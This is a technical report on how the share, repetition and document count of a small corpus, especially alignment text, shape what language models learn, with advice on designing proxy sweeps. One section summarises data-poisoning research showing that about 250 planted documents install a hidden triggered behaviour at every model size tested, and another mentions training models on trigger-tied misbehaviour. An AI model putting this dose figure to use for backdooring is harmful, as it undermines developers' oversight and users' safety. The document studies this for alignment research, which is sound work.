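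Dong (2026) proposes a different mechanism in *The Kinetics of Training*. Some abilities need several parts of a network to line up at once, and training on other text keeps undoing partly built circuits. Below a minimum concentration of relevant text, the circuit never forms. In experiments with small Pythia models, the ability appeared in all 10 runs above this minimum and in none of the 12 below it. Dong also found that a model could become unable to learn an ability if it first trained on ordinary text for too long, even though its validation loss kept falling smoothly. If this mechanism applies to alignment text, the threshold share depends on when developers add the text, a factor missing from the capacity theory.

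### Skills that differ in frequency

Dai and Zheng's capacity law also has a threshold share, below which the model learns none of the small source's specialised skills. But the law assumes that some skills are much more common than others.

Take a small source with share h and one large source that have the same constants, b for how quickly skill frequencies fall off and c for the scale of the loss. If the sources share H skills and the model has room for N, the threshold is

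h*/(1 − h*) = (H/N)^(b+1).

Suppose b is 0.4, the sources share 1,000 skills and the model has room for 100,000. The threshold is then 0.16%, so at a share of 0.1% the model learns nothing specific to the small source. The table gives the exact solution at several shares.

| Share | Specialised skills learned | Reducible loss on the small source, in units of c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.063 |
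| 0.3% | about 570 | 0.053 |
| 1% | about 2,660 | 0.038 |
| 10% | about 16,400 | 0.020 |

The threshold falls with capacity as N^−(b+1), the same relationship as in the theory of Gu and colleagues, with b in place of α. With room for a million skills, it would be 0.006%. The two theories differ above the threshold. In theirs, where facts are equally common, a slightly larger share is enough to learn everything. In this example, doubling the share from the threshold removes only about 18% of the reducible loss, so the loss curve is flat up to the threshold and then falls gradually.

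### When the curve is abrupt and when it is smooth

Learning rises abruptly with a corpus's share of the mix only if the corpus contains many items that are about equally rare and that other sources don't teach, because these items all become worth learning at nearly the same share. Random biographies fit this description almost perfectly, so they demonstrate the effect well but are unlike most text.

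Items that are much more common than others cross the threshold at smaller shares. In the experiment with 100 groups of biographies, a group's frequency was proportional to k^−1.5, where k is its rank. If the threshold frequency stays fixed, a share ten times as large lets the model learn about 4.6 times as many groups. Average accuracy therefore rises gradually, even though the model learns each group quite suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect for skills in general, with total loss able to fall smoothly while individual rare abilities appear suddenly. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be harder to see in varied sources, though they think individual facts still have them.

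Overlap with other sources also smooths the curve. Suppose the model learns a fact only if its frequency reaches one in a million, and web text already supplies 0.9 in a million. The small source then has to add only 0.1 in a million. Among thousands of partly familiar ideas, a few are likely to be just below their thresholds without the small source, so even its first tokens can have some effect. Dai and Zheng point out that overlap also makes the loss less sensitive to the mixture, because the model learns many of the shared ideas whatever the small source's share.

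The forgetting experiments showed smooth responses below 1%, but they used text the models had already learned, which is an extreme case of overlap. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of the biography experiments.

### One frequent idea or many rare facts

The effect of an alignment corpus may depend on whether the model learns it as one idea repeated thousands of times or as thousands of separate facts. If a corpus of 320,000 unrelated facts made up 0.1% of the training data for a 70-million-parameter model, each fact would account for about 3 in a billion training tokens, roughly 300 times fewer than a single biography needed in the biography experiment. If every document in the corpus taught the same lesson, that lesson would account for one token in a thousand, about 1,000 times more than a biography needed.

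This comparison probably makes a disposition look too easy to learn. A lesson about how an AI should behave may take much more capacity to store than a birthplace, and it may help predict only a few tokens in each document. It could still have a far lower threshold than a collection of facts of the same size. But the idea that a disposition behaves like one frequent item is a conjecture, and no published experiment has tested it directly by varying the share of an alignment corpus in pretraining.

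In Tice and colleagues' experiments, aligned documents lowered misalignment almost as much on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, as on the article questions. This suggests that the model did not learn each scenario as a separate fact, because then its textbook answers should hardly have changed.

Gu and colleagues found that a model can learn a general procedure from very little text. They added worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a collection of mathematical web pages, where they made up less than 0.02% of the tokens. When these pages were half the training mixture, the examples were less than 0.01% of all training tokens. A 70-million-parameter model still reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few for it to have memorised the possible lists. The task still had a threshold, but it was a tiny share of all training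 tokens.

*Bioalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern for an attitude when it fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to reduce the model's preference for synthetic over biological systems. The first 5.5 million tokens shifted the measured preference by 0.132, and all 22 million shifted it by 0.173. This would make sense if the corpus mainly taught one idea, but fine-tuning on a concentrated corpus is very different from adding 0.1% to the pretraining data.

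A corpus that teaches many specific rules, however, may behave more like a collection of facts. In one experiment from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The benefit shrank in both models when the midtraining documents described those two rules instead of demonstrating them. Learning the rest of the charter was evidently not enough to make the models follow every rule reliably.

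A real constitution probably contains both kinds of content. Honesty may come up in almost every document, while the right response to an unusual request from a developer may appear in only a few. At a share of 0.1%, a model could learn the general attitude but miss most of the details, and a single average score would not show the difference.

### Telling a threshold from a smooth curve

Exact-match accuracy can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If a correct answer has four tokens and the model's probability for each rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of producing the whole answer rises from 6% to 66%. The loss on those tokens would fall steadily. Gu and colleagues found the transition in validation loss as well as accuracy, so exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain their threshold.

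The average loss on whole documents can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model may learn the biographies' templates long before it learns anyone's birthplace, and an alignment corpus's tone long before its content. It is better to measure loss separately on the tokens that state a fact, a choice or the reason for a choice. If that loss is flat at small shares while the loss on the surrounding text falls, the model is learning only the style. Behavioural tests are still necessary, because a model that predicts the right reasons may not act on them.

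Repeating the sweep at several model sizes helps show whether a flat result comes from a threshold that larger models would pass. If capacity sets the threshold, going from 70 million to 7 billion parameters should lower the threshold frequency by a factor of 200 to 370, depending on whether one uses the observed or the predicted exponent. The charter did not change the smallest Gemma at doses that changed larger models, as one would expect if the threshold falls with size. A flat result in a small proxy is therefore poor evidence that a source will have no effect in the target run.

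Increasing model size doesn't always help, though. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about AIs that behave badly only when a special new token is present. They hoped that any bad behaviour learned in later training would stay tied to that token. The method reduced misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model but did not work reliably in models of 30 billion or 550 billion parameters from the same family. They suspect that it is sensitive to training settings. A developer who tests only two model sizes can't distinguish such effects from a threshold that falls with size, so they need to test at least three, and more if the results don't change steadily.

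Results broken down by item frequency give the most direct evidence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which splitting the loss by groups of examples revealed sudden improvements that the average had hidden. A developer could plant invented facts or rules in an alignment corpus at known frequencies, from one document in ten to one in 10,000. A single run would then test a thousandfold range, as in the experiment with 100 groups of biographies. If the model learns the common items and misses the rare ones, the frequency where learning stops is an estimate of the threshold for similar items. The threshold may be quite different for a broad disposition, so the planted items should include rules that the model must apply to new situations.

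A developer can also subsample the corpus by removing half the distinct facts or rules while keeping the share fixed, then test the model on those that remain. A large improvement suggests that they were too rare before, although the number of repetitions also changes and needs to be controlled for. If the corpus teaches a broad disposition, removing half the documents may make the results worse, because the rest show the same lesson in fewer situations.

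## Keeping the dose comparable between small runs and the target run

A proxy run can use the same share of the small source as the target run but give the model a much smaller dose of it. At the same share, a run one hundredth as long contains one hundredth as many tokens from the source, so the model may never train on most of the corpus.

### Share, repetitions and unique tokens

Rearranging the earlier formula for repetitions gives two expressions for the number of tokens a model sees from a source:

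hD = rU.

When D falls by a factor of 100, a developer can keep any two of h, r and U fixed, but the third has to change.

If a corpus of 100 million unique tokens makes up 0.1% of a 1-trillion-token target run, the model sees each document 10 times. At the same share of a 10-billion-token proxy run, it sees a tenth of the corpus once and the rest never, so the developer can't learn from the proxy whether repetition helps or harms. The developer can restore the 10 repetitions by cutting the corpus to 1 million tokens, raising the share to 10%, or doing some of each.

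| Run | Share | Unique tokens | Repetitions | Tokens seen from the source | Average gap between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target run | 0.1% | 100 million | 10 | 1 billion | 100 billion tokens |
| Proxy, nothing adjusted | 0.1% | 100 million | 0.1 | 10 million | no repeats |
| Proxy, corpus cut | 0.1% | 1 million | 10 | 10 million | 1 billion tokens |
| Proxy, share raised | 10% | 100 million | 10 | 1 billion | 1 billion tokens |
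| Proxy, some of each | 1% | 10 million | 10 | 100 million | 1 billion tokens |

Cutting the corpus reduces its variety. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the cut leaves 1,000 of the original 100,000 documents. If a rule appears in only 10 of the original documents, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the proxy run then provides no evidence about that rule.

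Variety also affects what a model learns from the documents that remain. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn categories, found that verbatim repetition may lead to memorisation, while varied wording helps models use the knowledge flexibly. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies into pretraining data as either exact copies or paraphrases. At high repetition, their 8-billion-parameter model recalled details from a name alone better after seeing paraphrases than after seeing exact copies. Paraphrasing did not help in the same way with test questions, which the model still failed to answer.

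The number of unique tokens can overstate how much variety is lost when a corpus is cut. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) points out that documents with the same meaning push a model in similar directions, so they count as fewer independent examples. If a generator produces 100,000 versions of 2,000 scenarios, the corpus is less varied than its size suggests, and cutting it to one version of each scenario would do less damage than a random cut.

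Raising the share to 10% in the proxy run keeps all the documents but displaces far more of the other text. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the data term B/D^β is 0.2 in the target run and β is 0.3. In a proxy run with a hundredth of the tokens, the term is about 0.8. Taking away 10% of the other text raises it by about 0.026, while a 0.1% share in the target run raises the term there by only 0.00006. If there is a threshold share, the proxy may also be above it while the target run is below it, and would then show an effect that the target run won't have.

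Neither remedy preserves the gap between repeats. This gap averages D/r tokens, so if r is fixed, it is smaller in a shorter run. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) argues that a repeat is largely redundant if the model still remembers the text. A proxy run that repeats a document every billion tokens may therefore gain less from each repeat, and memorise more, than a target run that repeats it every 100 billion.

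### Matching repetitions with a smaller corpus

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of cutting the corpus. They mixed web text with a small, high-quality source and searched for the share that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from that source. The source was about 120 million tokens of either WikiText (a selection of Wikipedia articles) or PubMed abstracts. They trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, and their target runs used about 3.8 billion tokens.

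For a proxy run 1/S as long as the target run, they kept only the first 1/S of the small source's documents. The number of repetitions at any share is then the same as in the target run:

r = h(D/S)/(U/S) = hD/U.

The developers of MiniMax-01 had already used this procedure but had not isolated the effect of repetition. Zhou and colleagues isolated it by running the same sweep with the whole corpus. The table gives the best share of WikiText in the target run and in proxy runs with about a sixteenth as many tokens.

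| Model size | Target run | Proxy, whole corpus | Proxy, corpus cut to 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 75% | 100% | 20% |
| 124 million | 35% | 100% | 15% |
| 345 million | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 757 million | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| 1.17 billion | 15% | 100% | 5% |

When the proxy run used the whole corpus, the largest model did best training on WikiText alone, because the run's 234 million tokens covered WikiText only twice. In the target run, training on WikiText alone would have taken 32 passes, and the best share was 15%, or about five passes. The proxy's estimate of the best share was therefore off by 85 percentage points. Cutting the corpus reduced the error to 10 points. The results for PubMed were similar, with errors of 70 points using the whole corpus and 15 points after cutting it.

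The method failed for the smallest model, which needed about 24 passes through WikiText in the target run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model this small can't learn enough from a sixteenth of the documents, however often it sees them. The same problem could affect 30-million-parameter proxies like those the Olmix team used.

In every row of the table, the proxy with the cut corpus gave a share that was too low. Lost variety may explain part of this, since repeating 7 million tokens five times teaches a model less than repeating 117 million tokens five times. A model early in training may also need more web text to learn basic language. The error is systematic, so averaging more runs of the same kind won't remove it.

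Developers can also keep the whole corpus and extrapolate from several run lengths. When Zhou and colleagues fitted a line to the best number of repetitions at two lengths, the error for the largest model and WikiText was 0.09, about the same as from one length with matched repetitions. With four lengths, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.109 for matching repetitions at four lengths. The advantage of matching is that it can use one short run per mixture, which takes 6% of the target run's tokens, while two lengths take 19% and four take 94%.

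When both small sources were mixed with web text, using one matched length gave an estimated best share of 7.5% for each source for the 757-million-parameter model, but the actual best share was 17.5%. Adding a second length gave the correct share.

Applying the method below 1% is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues mostly varied the share in steps of 5 percentage points. An error of 10 percentage points is small next to a share of 85%, but it is 100 times the whole share of a source at 0.1%. For such a small source, the ratio of the estimated share to the correct one matters more, and 5% is only a third of the correct 15%. Zhou and colleagues also looked for the share with the lowest loss, while a developer with an alignment corpus more often needs to predict the effect of a particular small share.

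*InfoLaw* (2026) and the law of Sedova and colleagues both use each source's repetitions as an input for predicting mixtures, although Zhou and colleagues write that they know of no published method that does. *InfoLaw* also describes two runs whose losses were similar early in training, but the run with more repetition then improved much more slowly, so a proxy run that stopped early would have missed the difference.

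### How the best share moves

In the largest study of repetition in mixtures discussed here, Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models. When they mixed 50 million tokens of German with English web text, the best share of German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

Sedova and colleagues found that the best dose for both models was about 1 billion German tokens, or 19 to 20 repetitions. This was a much smaller share of the larger model's training data because they gave each model about 100 training tokens per parameter, which made the larger model's run more than five times as long. The difference is therefore not good evidence that larger models need a much smaller share. The sweep for the larger model also stopped at about 20 repetitions, so its true best share may be higher than 1.9%.

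At the same number of training tokens, larger models did best with fewer repetitions and overfitted sooner, although they still reached a lower loss. A number of repetitions that is harmless for a small proxy may therefore harm the target model.

The size of the corpus matters because overfitting began at about the same number of repetitions regardless of how the models reached that number. A share that is safe for a corpus of 500 million tokens can be harmful for one of 50 million. The best share changes less than proportionally with U/D, the ratio of corpus size to run length, because the best number of repetitions rises with the length of the run and falls with the size of the corpus.

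Corpus size can have a large effect on the best number of repetitions, as shown in 30-billion-token runs with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers. With 120 million unique tokens in total, the best number reached about 30, or 12% of the training tokens. With 3 billion unique tokens, it stayed below 7, but the highest share in the sweep, 60%, allowed only six repetitions.

When the corpus is very small, adding slightly worse documents can be better than repeating the best ones. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and compared the top 1%, about 26 million tokens, with the next 9%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the larger set.

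Their law describes the falling value of repeats with

D_T = U·(1 + r₁·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))),

where r₁ is a fitted constant. The first few passes count almost fully, but the total can never exceed (1 + r₁)U. If r₁ is 15, ten passes are worth about 7.8 passes through new text.

The formula gives a reason for cutting the corpus. Dividing U and D by the same number S leaves r unchanged and divides both D_T and the total effective data by S. The data term A/D_eff^α grows by a factor of S^α at every share. Adding the small source therefore cuts that term by the same fraction in the proxy and target runs, but the absolute gain is larger in the proxy, by a factor of about four if α is 0.3 and S is 100. Developers should correct for this before using a short run's gain as a forecast.

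Cutting the corpus increases the law's data term but leaves its linear penalty on the share unchanged, so the law predicts that the best share in a proxy with a cut corpus will be slightly too high for the target run. Zhou and colleagues found that it was too low, which suggests that the law leaves out a harmful effect of shrinking the corpus or shortening the run.

### Evidence that the number of documents matters

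Cutting the corpus for small runs assumes that its effect depends on its share of the training data and how many times it is repeated, and that the total number of documents matters little. Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to teach a model a hidden behaviour, suggests that the number does matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment in pretraining.

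They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The training data for each run contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models for half and double the usual length to separate the effect of run length from that of model size. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

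The planted behaviour did not appear reliably with 100 documents, but it appeared at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect was similar even though the share differed 22-fold. Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at shares from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had seen.

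How much alignment text the target run needs, judging from a proxy run, depends heavily on whether the text's share of the training data or its token count determines the effect. Suppose 10 million tokens of alignment text, a 0.1% share, produce a useful effect in a 10-billion-token run. If share determines the effect, a 1-trillion-token target run needs 1 billion tokens of alignment text. If token count determines it, 10 million tokens are enough, a share of 0.001%.

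The result may not carry over to alignment text. All the planted documents taught one narrow response to a rare cue, which ordinary text is unlikely to contradict. An alignment corpus is meant to change how a model acts in many situations, and web text contains many competing examples of how AIs behave. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also found that further training on clean text weakened the planted response.

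The effect was also far above the threshold for success, and a saturated outcome could hide some dilution. However, the behaviour emerged at similar stages of training in all the models, especially with 500 planted documents, and at each stage the models had seen the same number of these documents.

### Evidence that dilution matters

Wei and colleagues found that dilution had a clear effect on memorisation. They inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each text up to 256 times. The inserted text totalled 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the shorter run and 0.016% of the longer one. At the same number of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less in the longer run on nearly every test.

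*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) varied run length and model size separately. The researchers added benchmark questions to the training data and measured how much better models did on those questions than on unseen ones. For a 124-million-parameter model that had seen each question 12 times, the advantage was 18 percentage points after about 5 billion tokens of training and too small to detect after about 37 billion.

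Larger models retained more of the inserted text. In runs of 7 billion tokens, four repetitions gave an advantage of 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. When Bordt and colleagues increased model size and run length together, the advantage from 12 repetitions was 15, 25, 32 and then 30 points, even though the inserted text's share of the run fell about 13-fold.

This partly reconciles the two sets of results. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, larger models were also trained for longer, so their greater ability to learn from a few documents could have offset the dilution. That effect doesn't explain the results of the runs that differed only in length, but those runs used small models and covered only a fourfold range of lengths.

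Forgetting could be a more general explanation. The total count should matter if a model keeps most of what it learns from each document, but if the effect fades between documents, then how often the model sees another document from the small source matters instead. At a fixed share, the average gap between these documents is the same in a run of any length, while at a fixed count it grows with the length of the run.

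Models can forget quickly. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions four times into the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Wei and colleagues also found that later exposure led to more memorisation. A model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than one that saw them throughout.

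The biography experiments also suggest that the effect doesn't depend on the number of exposures alone, because about 3,000 exposures were not enough at a share of 20%, while far fewer were enough at a higher share.

Holding the share fixed doesn't guarantee the same effect either. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), corrupted text raised perplexity on clean text by an amount that grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Both the exponent and the overall size of the increase changed with model size and training length. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that later in training, models need to see a sequence fewer times to memorise it. Documents seen late in a long run may therefore have more effect than the same documents in a short run.

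The surrounding text does not always dilute the effect. In fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), adding similar examples without a trait could make the trait stronger, even though the number of examples linked to the trait stayed fixed.

### Telling count from share

The most direct test changes the length of the run in two ways, once with the share fixed and once with the number of documents fixed. All runs should use the same model size, and the corpus should be large enough that no document repeats. Starting from 5 million tokens in a 5-billion-token run, the design could look like this:

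| Run length | Tokens from the source at a fixed share | Share at a fixed count of 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 5 million (0.1%) | 0.1% |
| 20 billion | 20 million (0.1%) | 0.025% |
| 80 billion | 80 million (0.1%) | 0.00625% |

The shortest run belongs to both series, so the test needs five runs with the small source. It also needs a run without the source at each length, because loss and behaviour change with more ordinary training. If the token count determines the effect, then as runs get longer, the difference from the run without the source will stay the same in the series fixed at 5 million tokens and grow in the series fixed at 0.1%. If the share determines the effect, the difference will shrink in the first series and stay the same in the second.

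The effect may well depend on something between the source's token count and its share of the run. Suppose it depends on n/D^κ, where n is the number of tokens from the source and D is the total number of tokens in the run. If κ is 0, only the count matters, and if κ is 1, only the share does. To estimate κ, a developer needs to test several doses at each run length and find which doses have equal effects. For example, if 5 million tokens in a 5-billion-token run have the same effect as 10 million in a 20-billion-token run, the required dose doubles when the run becomes four times as long, so κ is 0.5.

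For a target run of 1 trillion tokens, 200 times as long as the shortest run, the dose that matches those 5 million tokens depends heavily on κ:

| κ | Tokens needed in the target run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million | 0.0005% |
| 0.5 | 71 million | 0.007% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.1% |

The doses should produce effects of intermediate size, because runs where the behaviour is complete or hasn't begun will look alike whatever κ is. The mix of other sources and the way the small source is spread through training should also stay the same. Bordt and colleagues found that weight decay and the learning-rate schedule strongly affect forgetting, so a change in either could be mistaken for an effect of run length. A developer should estimate κ separately for loss and for behaviour, since a model may keep a corpus's style longer than its lessons. The developer should then repeat the test at a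 second model size.

A separate comparison measures what a model loses when a developer trains it on only a sample of the corpus. In a 10-billion-token run with a 0.1% share, one model trains on 10 million different tokens from the corpus once, and another trains on a 1-million-token sample ten times. Both runs use the same number of corpus tokens and displace the same text, so apart from chance, any difference comes from repeating a smaller sample. If the two models behave alike, a small sample is probably good enough for proxy runs of that size.

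## Designing a sweep for a rare source

A sweep for one rare source can be simpler than one for choosing a whole mixture, because only that source's share has to vary. The main difficulty is noise. Two runs with the same mixture end with slightly different losses if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. At a share of 0.1%, the source may affect the loss no more than a change of seed does.

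### Choose the outcome and the smallest effect that matters

The developer should first choose the outcome to measure and the smallest effect that would change the decision about including the corpus. If a corpus is worth including only when it lowers the rate of misaligned choices by at least 5 percentage points, the sweep doesn't need the extra runs that would detect a change of one point. Choosing the outcome in advance also guards against false positives, because a developer who tests 20 outcomes at the 5% significance level should expect one to look significant by chance.

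Loss is usually less noisy than behaviour. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Even on the same data, their accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, while their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was relatively stable. The paper also warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable sign of what a model can do, so a developer who cares about behaviour has to measure it despite the extra noise.

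Adding test questions reduces only part of that noise. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), sampling 1,000 test questions gave a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Tice and colleagues' error bars come from giving eight versions of the prompt to a single trained model, so they don't include variation between runs.

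*Signal and Noise* (2025) averages the scores of the last few checkpoints. This smooths out fluctuations within a run without extra training, but it does not remove the differences between seeds.

### Vary one share and shrink the others in proportion

Every run should use the same number of tokens and keep the other sources in the same proportions to one another. The runs then differ systematically only in the amount of the small source, so the developer can measure its effect without first estimating the effects of web text, code and books.

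The result applies to a target run that makes room for the source in the same way. To test whether this choice matters, it helps to include a few runs that take all the space from one other source, preferably the one most likely to affect the outcome. For an alignment corpus, that could be ordinary text about AI. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out such text lowered misalignment by itself, so if an alignment corpus replaced some of it, part of the corpus's apparent benefit might come from the removal.

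These extra runs are more informative at a 1% share than at 0.1%, because displacement should have roughly ten times the effect. If the developer can't detect a difference at 1%, the difference at 0.1% is probably negligible.

### Space the shares logarithmically

A suitable set of shares is 0, 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, where each positive share is about three times the one before. In the forgetting experiments, the curves bent at shares between 0.01% and 0.4%, depending on the source. A developer can't know in advance where the curve for a new corpus will bend, but logarithmic spacing puts runs on both sides of most plausible bends. Eight evenly spaced shares from 0 to 10% would include nothing between 0 and 1.4%.

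A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so a sweep that spaces the amounts of the source logarithmically also needs separate runs without it. These runs measure the baseline, which many formulas get wrong, and every estimate of the source's benefit depends on them.

The sweep should include at least one share above the planned one, so that the prediction is an interpolation. Testing large shares also shows whether the corpus has any effect. If a 3% share doesn't change the outcome, the cause is more likely to be the documents, the test or the size of the model than the share.

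The lowest useful share depends on the length of the run. In a run of 10 billion tokens, 0.01% is 1 million tokens, or about 1,000 documents. At 0.001%, only about 100 documents remain, and the result could depend heavily on which ones the developer chose.

### Repeat runs, especially at zero

The number of repeats depends on how much identical runs differ. For the loss of small models, a standard deviation of 0.01 is a cautious assumption:

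- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured 0.0082 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens.
- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured 0.0027 across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens.
- *SPICE* (2026) cites a study of 134-million-parameter models with four seeds, in which the standard deviation was at most 0.011.
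- In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), two runs of a standard 191-million-parameter model differed by 0.009.

These figures are for ordinary validation text, and the loss on a rare source may vary more. A developer can get a first estimate of this variation without training anything by measuring the loss on alignment text for the *PolyPythias* (2025) models, which cover five sizes with ten seeds each.

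To compare two shares with n runs each, let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and δ the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the 5% significance level, the comparison needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, n is 3.9, which rounds up to four runs at each share. Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

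| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per share, effect of 0.02 | Effect of 0.01 | Effect of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 16 | 63 |

The formula assumes that the developer already knows σ. If the only estimate comes from the eight runs in the comparison, the power falls to about 65%, and reaching 80% takes six runs at each share. Estimating σ from all the repeated runs in the sweep avoids most of this loss, as long as the noise is similar at every share.

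The same calculation works for behaviour. Suppose the rate of misaligned choices has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. In the alignment pretraining experiments, a straight line between the results at 0 and 1% implied a drop of 4 points at a 0.1% share, while a steep curve implied a drop of 31. Detecting a 4-point drop would take nine runs at each share, but telling a 4-point drop from a 31-point drop would take one or two. A small sweep can therefore distinguish between formulas whose predictions differ widely, even if it can't measure a slight benefit.

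The zero share should have the most runs because every other share is compared with it. If seven positive shares have equal numbers of runs, the comparisons are most precise when the zero share has √7 (about 2.6) times as many runs as each of them.

Using the same seeds at every share may reduce the noise further, because each run with the source can then be compared with a run without it that started from the same parameters and saw the other text in nearly the same order. *Loopback Transformer* reports differences between two model designs of −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064 for three seeds. The standard deviation of these differences is about 0.004. If two unrelated runs each had a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of their difference would be about 0.014.

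Pairing runs by seed may help less than expected. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a standard deviation of 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, almost as much as when the initial parameters changed too. Inserting a few documents might be enough to make two paired runs diverge from each other. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends measuring the spread of the paired differences in a pilot of about ten seeds. Developers who can't run a pilot should plan for as many runs as an unpaired comparison needs, but still use the same seeds, since this takes no extra compute.

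### Control which documents go in

Each run should receive an exact list of documents from the small source, placed at fixed, evenly spaced positions. The number of documents then doesn't vary by chance, and no run gets most of them near the end, when they may have more influence.

The lists should be nested, so that the list for 0.03% includes every document used at 0.01%, and so on. Sedova and colleagues built their corpora of different sizes this way. A difference in results between two shares then can't come from the larger share using an entirely different set of documents.

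It is harder to decide whether to use the same list of documents for every seed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes 36 runs (12 configurations with three seeds each) in which the training text stayed fixed, so the spread between seeds came only from the training process. Keeping the text fixed makes comparisons cleaner but doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular documents.

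For large samples, the choice of documents seems to matter little. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three separately drawn sets of 1 billion tokens, and the standard deviation of the loss was between 0.0002 and 0.003. Results should vary much more between lists of only 1,000 documents. A reasonable compromise is to draw two separate nested lists and use each for half of the seeds. If the two lists give clearly different results at a low share, the developer needs more lists, because more seeds with the same documents won't help.

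### Add a second model size

More repeats at one model size can't show whether the effect changes with size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, for example, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed a corpus of 100 million tokens with web text and varied how many times the model saw the corpus. When the corpus was mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 for a 50-million-parameter model. But 8 passes gave the lower loss for larger models, by 0.10 at 80 million parameters and by 0.52 at 520 million. An independent repeat with six new seeds gave 0.51.

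The corpus supplied 80% of the tokens in that study, so the size of the reversal is weak evidence of how a source at 0.1% would behave. But Ye and colleagues also found that the ranking of mixtures changes with scale. When they ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes, the longest sequence that kept the same order contained only 10.

At the second model size, runs at zero, the planned share and one larger share are enough to show whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears. If the number of training tokens stays the same, any change comes from the size of the model. If the target run is much longer than the proxy runs but uses a similar model, a second run length may be more useful than a second model size. Predicting the effect in a far larger model requires a third size, because two aren't enough to establish a trend.

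### A budget of 30 runs

This example sweep is for a planned share of 0.1%, and the outcome is loss on the small source. Every run uses 10 billion tokens. The last column gives the smallest difference in loss from the zero-share runs of the same model size that the developer has an 80% chance of detecting, if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.01.

| Model size | Share | Runs | Tokens from the source | Detectable effect |
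|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
| 400 million | 0.01% | 2 | 1 million | 0.023 |
| 400 million | 0.03% | 2 | 3 million | 0.023 |
| 400 million | 0.1% | 4 | 10 million | 0.018 |
| 400 million | 0.3% | 2 | 30 million | 0.023 |
| 400 million | 1% | 2 | 100 million | 0.023 |
| 400 million | 3% | 1 | 300 million | 0.030 |
| 400 million | 10% | 1 | 1 billion | 0.030 |
| 400 million | 1%, replacing only text about AI | 2 | 100 million | 0.023 |
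| 1.6 billion | 0 | 3 | 0 | |
| 1.6 billion | 0.1% | 3 | 10 million | 0.023 |
| 1.6 billion | 1% | 2 | 100 million | 0.026 |

One run each is enough at 3% and 10%, where the effect should be well above the noise. Two runs at 0.01% will reveal a steep early drop but not a gentle one. The remaining runs of the smaller model can reuse the six seeds from the 0% runs, so each can be compared with a 0% run that has the same seed.

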